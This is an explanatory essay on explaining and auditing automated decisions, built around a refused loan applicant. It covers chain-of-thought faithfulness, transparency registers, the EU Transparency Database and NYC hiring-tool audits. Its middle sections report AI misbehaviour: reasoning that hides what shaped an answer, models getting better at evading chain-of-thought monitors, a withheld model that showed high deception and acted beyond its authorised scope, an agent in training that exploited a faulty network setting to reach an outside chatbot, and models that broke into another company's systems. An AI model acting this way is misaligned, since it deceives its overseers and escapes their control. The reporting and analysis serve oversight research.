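*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it omits a hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Suppose a staff note in the applicant's file calls her a poor risk, but the model's chain of thought discusses only her income and missed payments. If those did count against her and the note changed the outcome, the chain of thought would be accurate but would omit what she most needed to know.

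Tests with planted hints are also a poor measure of how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because they count only answers that a hint has changed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead asked models pairs of questions separately and without hints, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". It found that models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the study attributes the pattern to a bias towards yes or no that the arguments hide. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

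This record is far better than the 39% and 25% figures, but the studies measure different things. Paired questions expose only rationalisations that end in a contradiction. They would miss a model that gave too much weight to staff notes in every file, because its answers would be consistent.

Training may explain some of the omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so the model could score about 75% by copying them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made the model mention the hints substantially more often. The omissions are therefore not inevitable, at least in a simple setting where researchers know which shortcut to look for.

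### Rationales requested afterwards

A language model can easily justify an answer that it didn't work out. To produce examples for study, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the correct answer and asked for "a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that led to it. A lender could similarly tell a model that a loan application was refused and ask it to write a letter explaining why. The letter might be sensible and even correct about the applicant's file, but the reasons it gave might not be the ones that led to the refusal.

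The reasons a model gives also change with its training and instructions. *Follow the Norm* trained versions of each of three mid-sized models on either everyday rules about fairness and cheating or inverted, self-interested forms of those rules. The models then had to choose an action and give a rationale in each of 100 dilemmas. In one, executives had interfered in an investigation. The original LLaMA model chose to reveal the interference and cited transparency and fairness. The version trained on inverted rules chose to say that the investigation had found no issues, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage".

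Two researchers classified samples of the rationales without knowing which version had produced them. They classified 40% of the original LLaMA model's rationales as appeals to safety rules or professional limits and 40% as appeals to moral principles. After the inverted training, 85% were appeals to self-interest. Simply instructing that version to be honest and fair made all its rationales appeals to moral principles, and the opposite instruction made 85% of the original model's rationales self-interested. These percentages are based on about 20 rationales per condition, and all the dilemmas were variations on two scenarios. The shift was also weaker in another model, Qwen, where about 70% of rationales were still moral after the inverted training.

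The models trained on inverted rules scored highest for stating a position explicitly and acting on it consistently. *Follow the Norm* points out that this makes their accounts harder to contest, because a vague or contradictory justification alerts the reader that something is wrong. It still recommends that forums treat rationales as testimony they can question. An affected person then has something definite to dispute, and an auditor can look for the training data or instructions that shaped the account.

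But the lender writes the model's instructions, so it can influence both the recommendation and the model's explanation of it. A reviewer who receives a principled explanation of the refusal would want to know whether the lender told the model to sound principled.

### Studying the computation inside the model

Researchers can examine the model's internal computation instead of relying on the text it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

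The schoolbook method justifies the answer 95, since anyone can follow it and confirm the sum, but it does not explain how this model arrived at the number. The difference hardly matters in arithmetic. A loan recommendation, however, has no correct answer that a reader can confirm independently, so the model could give a reasonable justification for a recommendation it reached in a quite different way.

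Internal studies come closest to the process itself, but they also require judgement. Researchers usually try to identify a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour, and they must choose among several defensible ways of doing so. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a companion study that varied seven such choices and compared the conclusions in pairs. In 73.2% of the pairs, the two sets of choices led to opposite conclusions about the claim under test. If the lender and the applicant each hired an expert to examine the refusal, they could disagree without either having made a mistake. They would also need access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model from another company may not have. (Finding which step of a longer automated process caused a result is a separate problem.)

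### Monitors that read the chain of thought

Written reasoning still has some value. AI developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read what a model writes and does and to flag misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, called this method imperfect but promising and warned that it might be fragile.

Recent tests suggest that a model's chain of thought can help explain its behaviour but can also leave out what influenced an answer. For its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI had monitors answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether the model had tried to cheat on a coding task. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. But monitors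 reading the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", though Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

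Gema and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their stronger monitor scored how far each answer followed the user's preference. Given one answer that followed it and one that didn't, the monitor would rank them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the chain of thought raised this by only one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and didn't detectably improve it when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points in both settings.

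How much a chain of thought reveals depends partly on whether the model needs it. A model that can't solve a problem without writing down the steps has to put at least some of them where a monitor can read them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results appear in the same OpenAI report, measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without written reasoning, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of a model evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Recommending whether to grant an ordinary loan is probably such a task.

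OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the older GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

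Reviewing a single refusal is harder than even a good monitor's job. A developer that watches thousands of tasks can miss some misconduct and still learn a great deal about its model, but the reviewer has only one file. If the chain of thought mentions the staff note, the reviewer has a valuable lead. A missing mention doesn't show that the note had no effect.

### A perfect explanation

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, and every recommendation came with a complete and correct account of the computation behind it. The applicant might learn that the model recommended refusal because her file listed two missed payments and an employee's note called her a poor risk, and that without either of these it would have recommended approval. This account would be useful, if only because she would find out about the note.

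But, as with the formula, she would not learn from the account that one of the missed payments was someone else's. It also would not settle whether an employee's opinion of an applicant should count at all, which is a question about the lender's policy and the law.

The explanation might trace the refusal to several parties, including the employee who wrote the note and the company that trained the model. It would not establish which of them had to answer to her, or oblige any of them to reconsider the loan.

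## Publishing information about systems, procedures and decisions

An organisation can also disclose information before anyone asks for an explanation. A lender might publish its scoring formula, which describes the system, or its procedure for how staff and software should handle applications. It might also give each refused applicant a statement of reasons, which sets out the decision and the grounds for it. A lender that does any of these can call itself transparent, but only the statement of reasons concerns a particular refusal.

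### Registers and model documentation

A register of algorithms is a public list of the automated tools that an organisation or government uses, usually with a short description of each. Model documentation, such as a model card, covers one tool in more depth. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. AI companies publish longer documents called system cards, and some employers publish summaries of bias audits.

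New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. The city says the March 2026 edition documented a record number. But a 2026 audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). One concern was that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools.

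A record number of entries could mean that agencies use more tools or that they report more of the ones they have, and the count doesn't show how many they leave out. These omissions can mislead people who use the list to find out whether software played a part in a decision. A resident whose case went through an unlisted tool would find nothing and might conclude that a person had handled it.

DiNapoli's office had already examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the education department, and reported "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" in 2023. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the office's recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started assessing the risks of its tools, though some of these assessments were voluntary. It still had no formal process for handling the public's concerns about AI systems,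 including those on the list. The City Council has passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools and create a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026, but when City & State reported on the audit, the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

A lender could do much better than New York by publishing a complete and accurate entry for its credit score, with the formula, the threshold of 500 and good test results. (In practice it might call the formula a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria did.) The refused applicant could then enter her income of 2,400 euros and the one missed payment she remembers into the formula and get 510 points, enough for approval.

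Publishing the formula would help her see that something was wrong, but not what. If the lender had recorded her income as 2,200 euros, she would have scored 310 + 220 − 40 = 490 and received the same refusal. The lender might also have used an older formula. The published entry contains nothing from her file, so it wouldn't show her the other person's missed payment. A journalist who doesn't know her income or payment history couldn't tell that anything was wrong. If the lender used a language model, the applicant would have no formula to work through.

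### Published procedures

The lender's published procedure might look like this:

1. A credit bureau supplies the applicant's payment history.
2. An employee confirms that each entry belongs to the applicant.
3. Software calculates the score.
4. A loan officer reviews any score from 450 to 499 before the lender refuses.

An employee who followed this procedure should have caught the stray payment at the second step, and the loan officer would have had another chance at the fourth. But the applicant can't tell from the procedure whether anyone checked her entries or looked at her 470. The procedure does give her a standard to hold the lender to. If a reviewer later finds that the employee skipped the check, the lender has broken its own rules, and her complaint is stronger than if the lender had never promised one.

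OpenAI, for example, has published procedures for deciding whether to release its models and has also announced an individual decision. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU.

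OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the reviews OpenAI conducts before each move, which cover both the model and its safeguards. Before employees can use a model outside its isolated research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily others can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work. Before public release, the company runs further tests, re-examines warnings from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It publishes the results in a system card.

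OpenAI also wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Readers therefore can't assume that a complete safety case exists for a given model.

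On 28 September 2026, the day OpenAI published those guidelines, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI confirmed the decision. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its own actions.

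An outsider could confirm that the model didn't appear in October and see that Jain's reasons were the sort a safety review should produce. To check the decision itself, they would need the test results, the passing mark that applied in September, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If OpenAI had shelved the model mainly because it was too expensive to run, for example, an outsider with only Jain's summary would have had difficulty finding out.

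Several researchers made similar points the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made", and that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the decision but said the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

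It is also unclear which published standard the model failed. The *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for a model's capabilities, but Jain's reasons concerned this model's behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers behaviour in more detail, but OpenAI published it seven weeks after the decision. A reviewer who used it to judge the September decision would risk the same mistake as one who judged the refused loan by a later threshold.

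OpenAI has disclosed much more about some other events. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. Readers can question such an account, for instance by asking why the last step took so long. After an earlier incident in July, in which OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports, so the public had more than OpenAI's version. A company can evidently disclose a good deal about an event without releasing the model involved.

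Future release decisions may become easier to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. But a published procedure alone doesn't let the public tell whether it was followed, just as the loan applicant can't tell whether an employee checked her file as required.

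### Statements of reasons in the EU's Transparency Database

A statement of reasons explains a particular decision. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and other internet services, requires companies that host users' content to write one whenever they restrict content or an account. The company must tell the affected user what it restricted, which facts it relied on and whether it used automation. It must also name the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and describe how to seek redress.

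Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, which makes it an unusually large source of evidence about what companies disclose when the law requires them to account for individual decisions.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested the database against ten questions that a reader would need answered to understand a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The test began with the database's schema, the fixed set of 35 fields that make up a statement. A question counted as fully answered if it had its own field, and as partly answered if that field could hold only part of the answer or if a reader could only infer the answer from other fields.

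The schema answered four questions fully, two partly and four not at all. It was strong on who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result. It had no field for these four:

- why the matter wasn't already settled, for instance because the evidence conflicted or the rule called for judgement;
- what the restriction depends on, such as a policy staying in force;
- whether anyone can derive the decision again from the same material, and which parts they can't repeat;
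- where and on what grounds someone can challenge it.

The notice that a platform sends to a user must explain how to appeal, but the Commission left this information out of the public version. Researchers who read only the public entries, as Brandes did, therefore can't tell whether users received proper appeal instructions.

Brandes corrected three of the schema grades, two before grading any real statements and one afterwards. Without these corrections, the count would have been two full answers, three partial and five missing. The four questions in the list had no field under either count.

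Brandes also examined 25 real statements, because free text might have filled the gaps. A program shuffled the 396 platforms listed in the database into an order fixed in advance. For each platform in turn, Brandes took the first statement that the database's search page listed for 2 November 2026, skipping platforms with none that day. Brandes went through 54 platforms to collect the 25 statements. Two of the statements came from 10 and 13 November because of database errors. The sample included Reddit, Pinterest, Airbnb, Twitch, several national marketplaces and a news site.

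A language model graded each statement on each question, using rules Brandes wrote before opening any of the statements. A separate language model reviewed the grades, which were then revised once, and Brandes checked them all. Text that would be equally true of any similar decision on the same platform could earn at most a partial grade.

| Question | Field in the schema | Full answer | Partial answer | No answer |
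|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why wasn't the matter already settled? | No | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What does the restriction depend on? | No | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Can anyone derive the decision again? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| How can someone challenge it? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Only two statements touched on any of the four missing questions. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least indicated that the platform wasn't certain. The other told a host that they could return to short-term stays by updating some registration information.

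The result for the rule is more surprising because the schema has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text gave that explanation. Fifteen of these repeated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but not what in the item had broken it. Brandes had expected most statements to include a full explanation.

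The count of seven full answers depends on how strictly one reads them. It includes a photograph that a platform rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue", which is narrower than the official ground but doesn't tell the user whether the picture was blurred, dark or too small. After reading 13 statements, Brandes adopted a stricter rule that required a fact about the particular item. Only one statement passed. It named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use, so the developer knew exactly what to fix or dispute. Brandes reports both results but treats the original rule as the main one because it came first.

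The study has a single author, who wrote the ten questions after looking at the database's schema. No independent person repeated the language model's grading. A simple keyword search gave the same result in all but two of 95 comparisons, but it didn't cover the question about the rule, which needed the most judgement. Each platform contributed one statement, so a small marketplace counted as much as Reddit, and the percentages can't be applied to the database's 4.7 billion entries. The finding about the schema is much firmer, because anyone can check a list of 35 fields. The finding that there were no answers about repeating or challenging a decision is also less open to interpretation than whether seven of the reasons were good or only one.

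A lender's statement of reasons could have the same weakness. "We refused your application because your credit score was too low" restates the ground for refusal and doesn't help the applicant. If the statement were "We counted two missed payments, one to your electricity company in March and one to a mobile phone company in August", she would see the mistake at once because she had never been a customer of the phone company. Only a disclosure this detailed would show her the stray payment.

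However, the applicant can see the error only if the lender gives her the details. A public version without personal data would presumably leave out the company names and dates, and a stranger wouldn't recognise the error anyway, because only the applicant knows which payments were hers.

### When more information conceals

The lender could also give the applicant the details in a form she can't use. It might send her 300 pages containing every monthly report from the credit bureau, the formula, its test results and its internal policies. The stray payment would be on one of those pages, perhaps under an account number and a code for late payment, and she might miss it even though the lender had disclosed everything.

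This can happen without bad intent. An employee who fears a complaint about missing documents has a reason to include them all, and the applicant can't tell whether the lender was being cautious or hiding something. Either way, the lender can say that she had the information.

The Transparency Database has a similar problem with volume. At one statement per second, a person would need about 149 years to read it, so researchers have to use software to sort and count the entries. Software works best with fixed fields. If a platform explained in free text what a restriction depended on, someone analysing millions of statements could easily miss the explanation because the schema has no field for it.

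Some entries fill a field without informing anyone. In one statement, Brandes found the word "VIDE", French for "empty", where the platform should have stated the facts it relied on. A program that checks for blank fields would accept it. Another platform stated that the team making the decision didn't know the date of the content, so it had entered the date of the decision in order to upload the statement. A third listed five possible reasons for a restriction. A keyword pointed to one of them, that the content wasn't in German, but another field gave the content's language as German. A user who received those five reasons might have to rebut all of them without knowing which one led to the restriction.

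Giving less information doesn't solve this by itself. The phrase "insufficient creditworthiness" is no more useful to the refused applicant than 300 pages. Brandes cites a user study by Chris Norval and colleagues, who found that the structure of a disclosure affects whether it achieves its purpose. A good structure for the applicant would probably be a short notice listing the payments the lender counted, with the full file available if she wants to look further. A regulator investigating the lender might prefer the 300 pages if they were searchable.

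### The case for disclosure

Publication can reveal a pattern of errors that a notice to one person can't. If the credit bureau matches payments to people by name and date of birth, it may have made the same mistake with many applicants, each of whom would see only their own puzzling refusal. A researcher with access to thousands of anonymous statements might notice that refusals for missed payments had doubled since the lender changed bureaus, and a journalist could ask why. The regulator might then investigate the matching, and the lender would have to correct the files of people who had never complained. The refused applicant could then get her loan without having discovered the error herself.

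Researchers already use the Transparency Database to look for patterns across platforms. Brandes cites three studies that found large differences in what the platforms submit. A regulator can use such differences to decide where to look first, even if most individual statements are vague. Brandes's criticism was possible only because the Commission had published the schema and the statements, just as outside experts could question OpenAI's decision only because they knew about it.

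People also need to know that someone has made a decision about them before they can ask for a review. A loan applicant will usually notice a refusal, but if a platform shows a user's posts to fewer people, the user may assume that other people have lost interest. A statement of reasons corrects that impression even if the reasons are poor. Similarly, a resident can learn from a public register that an agency uses software in cases like hers.

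These benefits are considerable, but they depend on what someone else does with the information. The researcher who notices a jump in refusals can't tell from anonymous statements which applicants had another person's payment in their file, or rule out that more people missed payments that year. To find out, somebody has to inspect the lender's files, and publishing statements doesn't oblige the lender to allow that.

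## Audits of systems and organisations

An auditor may see things that a reader of published statements can't. The lender could give an auditor access to its formula, files and offices, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Whether the auditor then finds the stray payment depends mostly on what the audit examines.

### What auditors examine

Some auditors compare outcomes across groups, such as how often applicants of each sex or race succeeded over a year. The news organisation ProPublica did something similar with COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. Verma and colleagues credit ProPublica's audit with revealing systemic racial bias.

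Other auditors test technical performance. They might check how many of the people the lender approved later repaid. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before the company released it. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could then edit METR's draft summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

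An audit of an organisation's processes checks whether its staff have sensible procedures and follow them. The New York state comptroller conducted this kind of audit in 2026, on how New York City manages its AI tools. A year earlier, the same office had reported that the state had no effective AI governance framework for its own agencies, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. At the lender, such an auditor would check whether employees actually confirm that each missed payment belongs to the applicant.

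Auditors can also test an organisation's claims against its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems.

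It also matters who does the auditing. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors have more credibility, but if they start after launch, a faulty system may do harm for some time before anyone fixes it.

### The impact ratio

Audits of outcomes often use a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people approved divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the lender, which approves 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

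men's selection rate = 50 / 100 = 0.5

women's selection rate = 40 / 100 = 0.4

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures to illustrate a hiring tool. In employment, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio of this kind below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The lender would narrowly pass this test, called the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

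The refused applicant is one of the 60 women the lender turned down. If the lender had approved her and refused one of the 40 successful women instead, it would still have approved 40 of 100 women, and the ratio would still be 0.8. If the lender corrected only her case, it would have approved 41 women, and the ratio would be 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Approving any other refused woman instead would have had the same effect.

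The ratio depends only on how many members of each group the lender approved, not on which ones. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 women out of 100, and all of them give a ratio of 0.8. The lender could have chosen the 40 women at random and produced the same audit result.

One error can still change the result. With 39 approved women the ratio would be 0.78, below four-fifths, and correcting a single refusal would raise it to 0.8. But the auditor couldn't tell from the figures which refusal was wrong, or even whether any was.

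For tools that produce scores, New York City requires a slightly different calculation: the auditor counts how many members of each group scored above the sample median. If the lender's median were 550, the applicant would fall below it with either her recorded score of 470 or her correct score of 510. Correcting her file would have got her the loan but would not have changed this audit's figures.

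An auditor could divide the applicants into smaller groups, for instance by sex, age and income together, but swapping two members of the same group would still make no difference. The problem disappears only when each group contains one person, and by then the auditor is reviewing individual decisions.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 made impact ratios compulsory for some employers in New York City. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the duties of employers and employment agencies that use software to help them substantially in assessing candidates for jobs or promotions. They must:

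- have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these;
- publish a summary of the latest results, including how many people the tool assessed whose category was unknown;
- tell candidates who live in the city, 10 business days before using the tool, that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

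Under New York City's AI hiring law, an auditor doesn't count as independent if it works for the employer or the tool's vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or has a direct financial interest in either company. The city doesn't approve or list auditors, so employers can choose their own. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

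Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold and does not require employers to act on the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though it might be breaking federal, state or city discrimination laws. The department enforces only the duties to audit and notify, and it refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A candidate whom the tool confused with someone else would have no complaint under the law if her employer had published its audit and sent its notices on time. By contrast, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

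Few New York employers published audits or notices at first. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for them in the months after enforcement began. Of the employers they checked, 267 had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction. The students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, and outsiders can hardly check. The researchers also suspected that some employers were withholding unfavourable audits, because a published ratio that suggests discrimination could lead to a lawsuit that costs more than the fine. The few published audits may therefore show better results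 than the tools in general use would. *Null Compliance* (2024), the paper behind the Consumer Reports article, also avoids calling them "bias audits" because they measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while more than 98% of them, according to an industry report, used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated assessment.

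In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but an audit that compares many groups has many chances to produce a low ratio, especially where a group is small. When the researchers counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both combined separately, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of these was by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with low ratios, a group of non-White applicants succeeded at less than four-fifths the rate of a group of White applicants. The rest showed no such clear pattern.

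The audits had a more basic problem, which was that nobody knew the race or sex of many applicants. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

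lowest rate = approved members / (known members + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (approved members + unknown applicants) / (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose another 20 people of unknown sex had applied to the lender. If all 20 were women and the lender refused them, the women's rate would be 40 / 120, or about 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the lender approved them, the rate would be 60 / 120 = 0.5 and the ratio would be 1. A published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a clear failure of the four-fifths rule or equal approval rates.

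By this method, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues think it unlikely that all the unknown applicants came from one group, and when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many audits gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

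Some audits used test data instead of the tool's decisions about real applicants. The law permits this where an employer has too few past decisions for a statistically meaningful audit, and the city has set no requirements for the test data. Gerchick and colleagues identified test data in 16% of the reports and couldn't tell what kind of data another 9% had used. In some cases the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

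The real data in an audit might come from other companies. Employers that use the same hiring tool can pool their records, and an employer new to the tool can rely on an audit that includes none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue included results from the same analyses. A candidate who reads such a report on an employer's website usually can't tell how much of it concerns that employer. This matters because employers set different passing scores for the same tool.

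Old audits also disappeared. When the second year's audits were due, some employers or auditors posted the new one at the same web address, overwriting the first. The researchers had started saving copies, but someone removed one report before they could save it. A candidate rejected in 2023 who looked for the audit a year later might find only the newer one, based on different data. She might not learn whether the tool had changed, because reports often gave no version number. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

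Despite these gaps, some auditors and vendors drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't "influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

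### How the city checked the audits

The city could have caught some of these problems. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

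These 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. But it is hard to see how careful reviewers could differ this much. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits and so has an interest in employers taking the law seriously.

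The department relied mainly on complaints to decide whom to investigate, but it received extremely few, and candidates who tried to complain could easily fail to reach it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

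The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified, though it might look into some. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

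### Patterns and sampled files

Audits of outcomes can still help individuals. Suppose the lender deducted 40 points from anyone who had taken more than a year off work. A reviewer who took that rule as given and checked refusals one at a time might find every score correct and every refusal consistent with the lender's rules. Only someone who compared groups of applicants would notice that the deduction fell mainly on women who had cared for children. The lender might then have to defend the rule or drop it, and dropping it would help many women who had never complained.

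Some people go further and treat audits as essential to accountability. Verma and colleagues quote the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which give auditability "a key role" in accountability, especially in critical applications. The guidelines separately recommend "adequate and accessible redress", so even on this view an audit is only part of what the refused applicant needs.

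Auditors can also review individual decisions. They take a sample of case files, go back to the evidence, and decide each case again. The comptroller's auditors did this when they re-examined the 32 companies. The department had judged each company against a standard, so the auditors could compare their own conclusions with the department's and find the discrepancies without an impact ratio.

An auditor could do the same with the lender's refusals. Suppose the lender refuses 5,000 people in a year and the auditor picks 100 of them at random. The auditor must check the payment history with the credit bureau, the companies concerned or the applicants themselves, because recalculating the scores from the lender's files would only confirm the 470. If 3% of all refusals involve another person's missed payment, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

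1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The auditor will therefore very probably discover that the lender mixes people up. But the chance that the sample includes this particular applicant is 100 / 5,000, or 2%.

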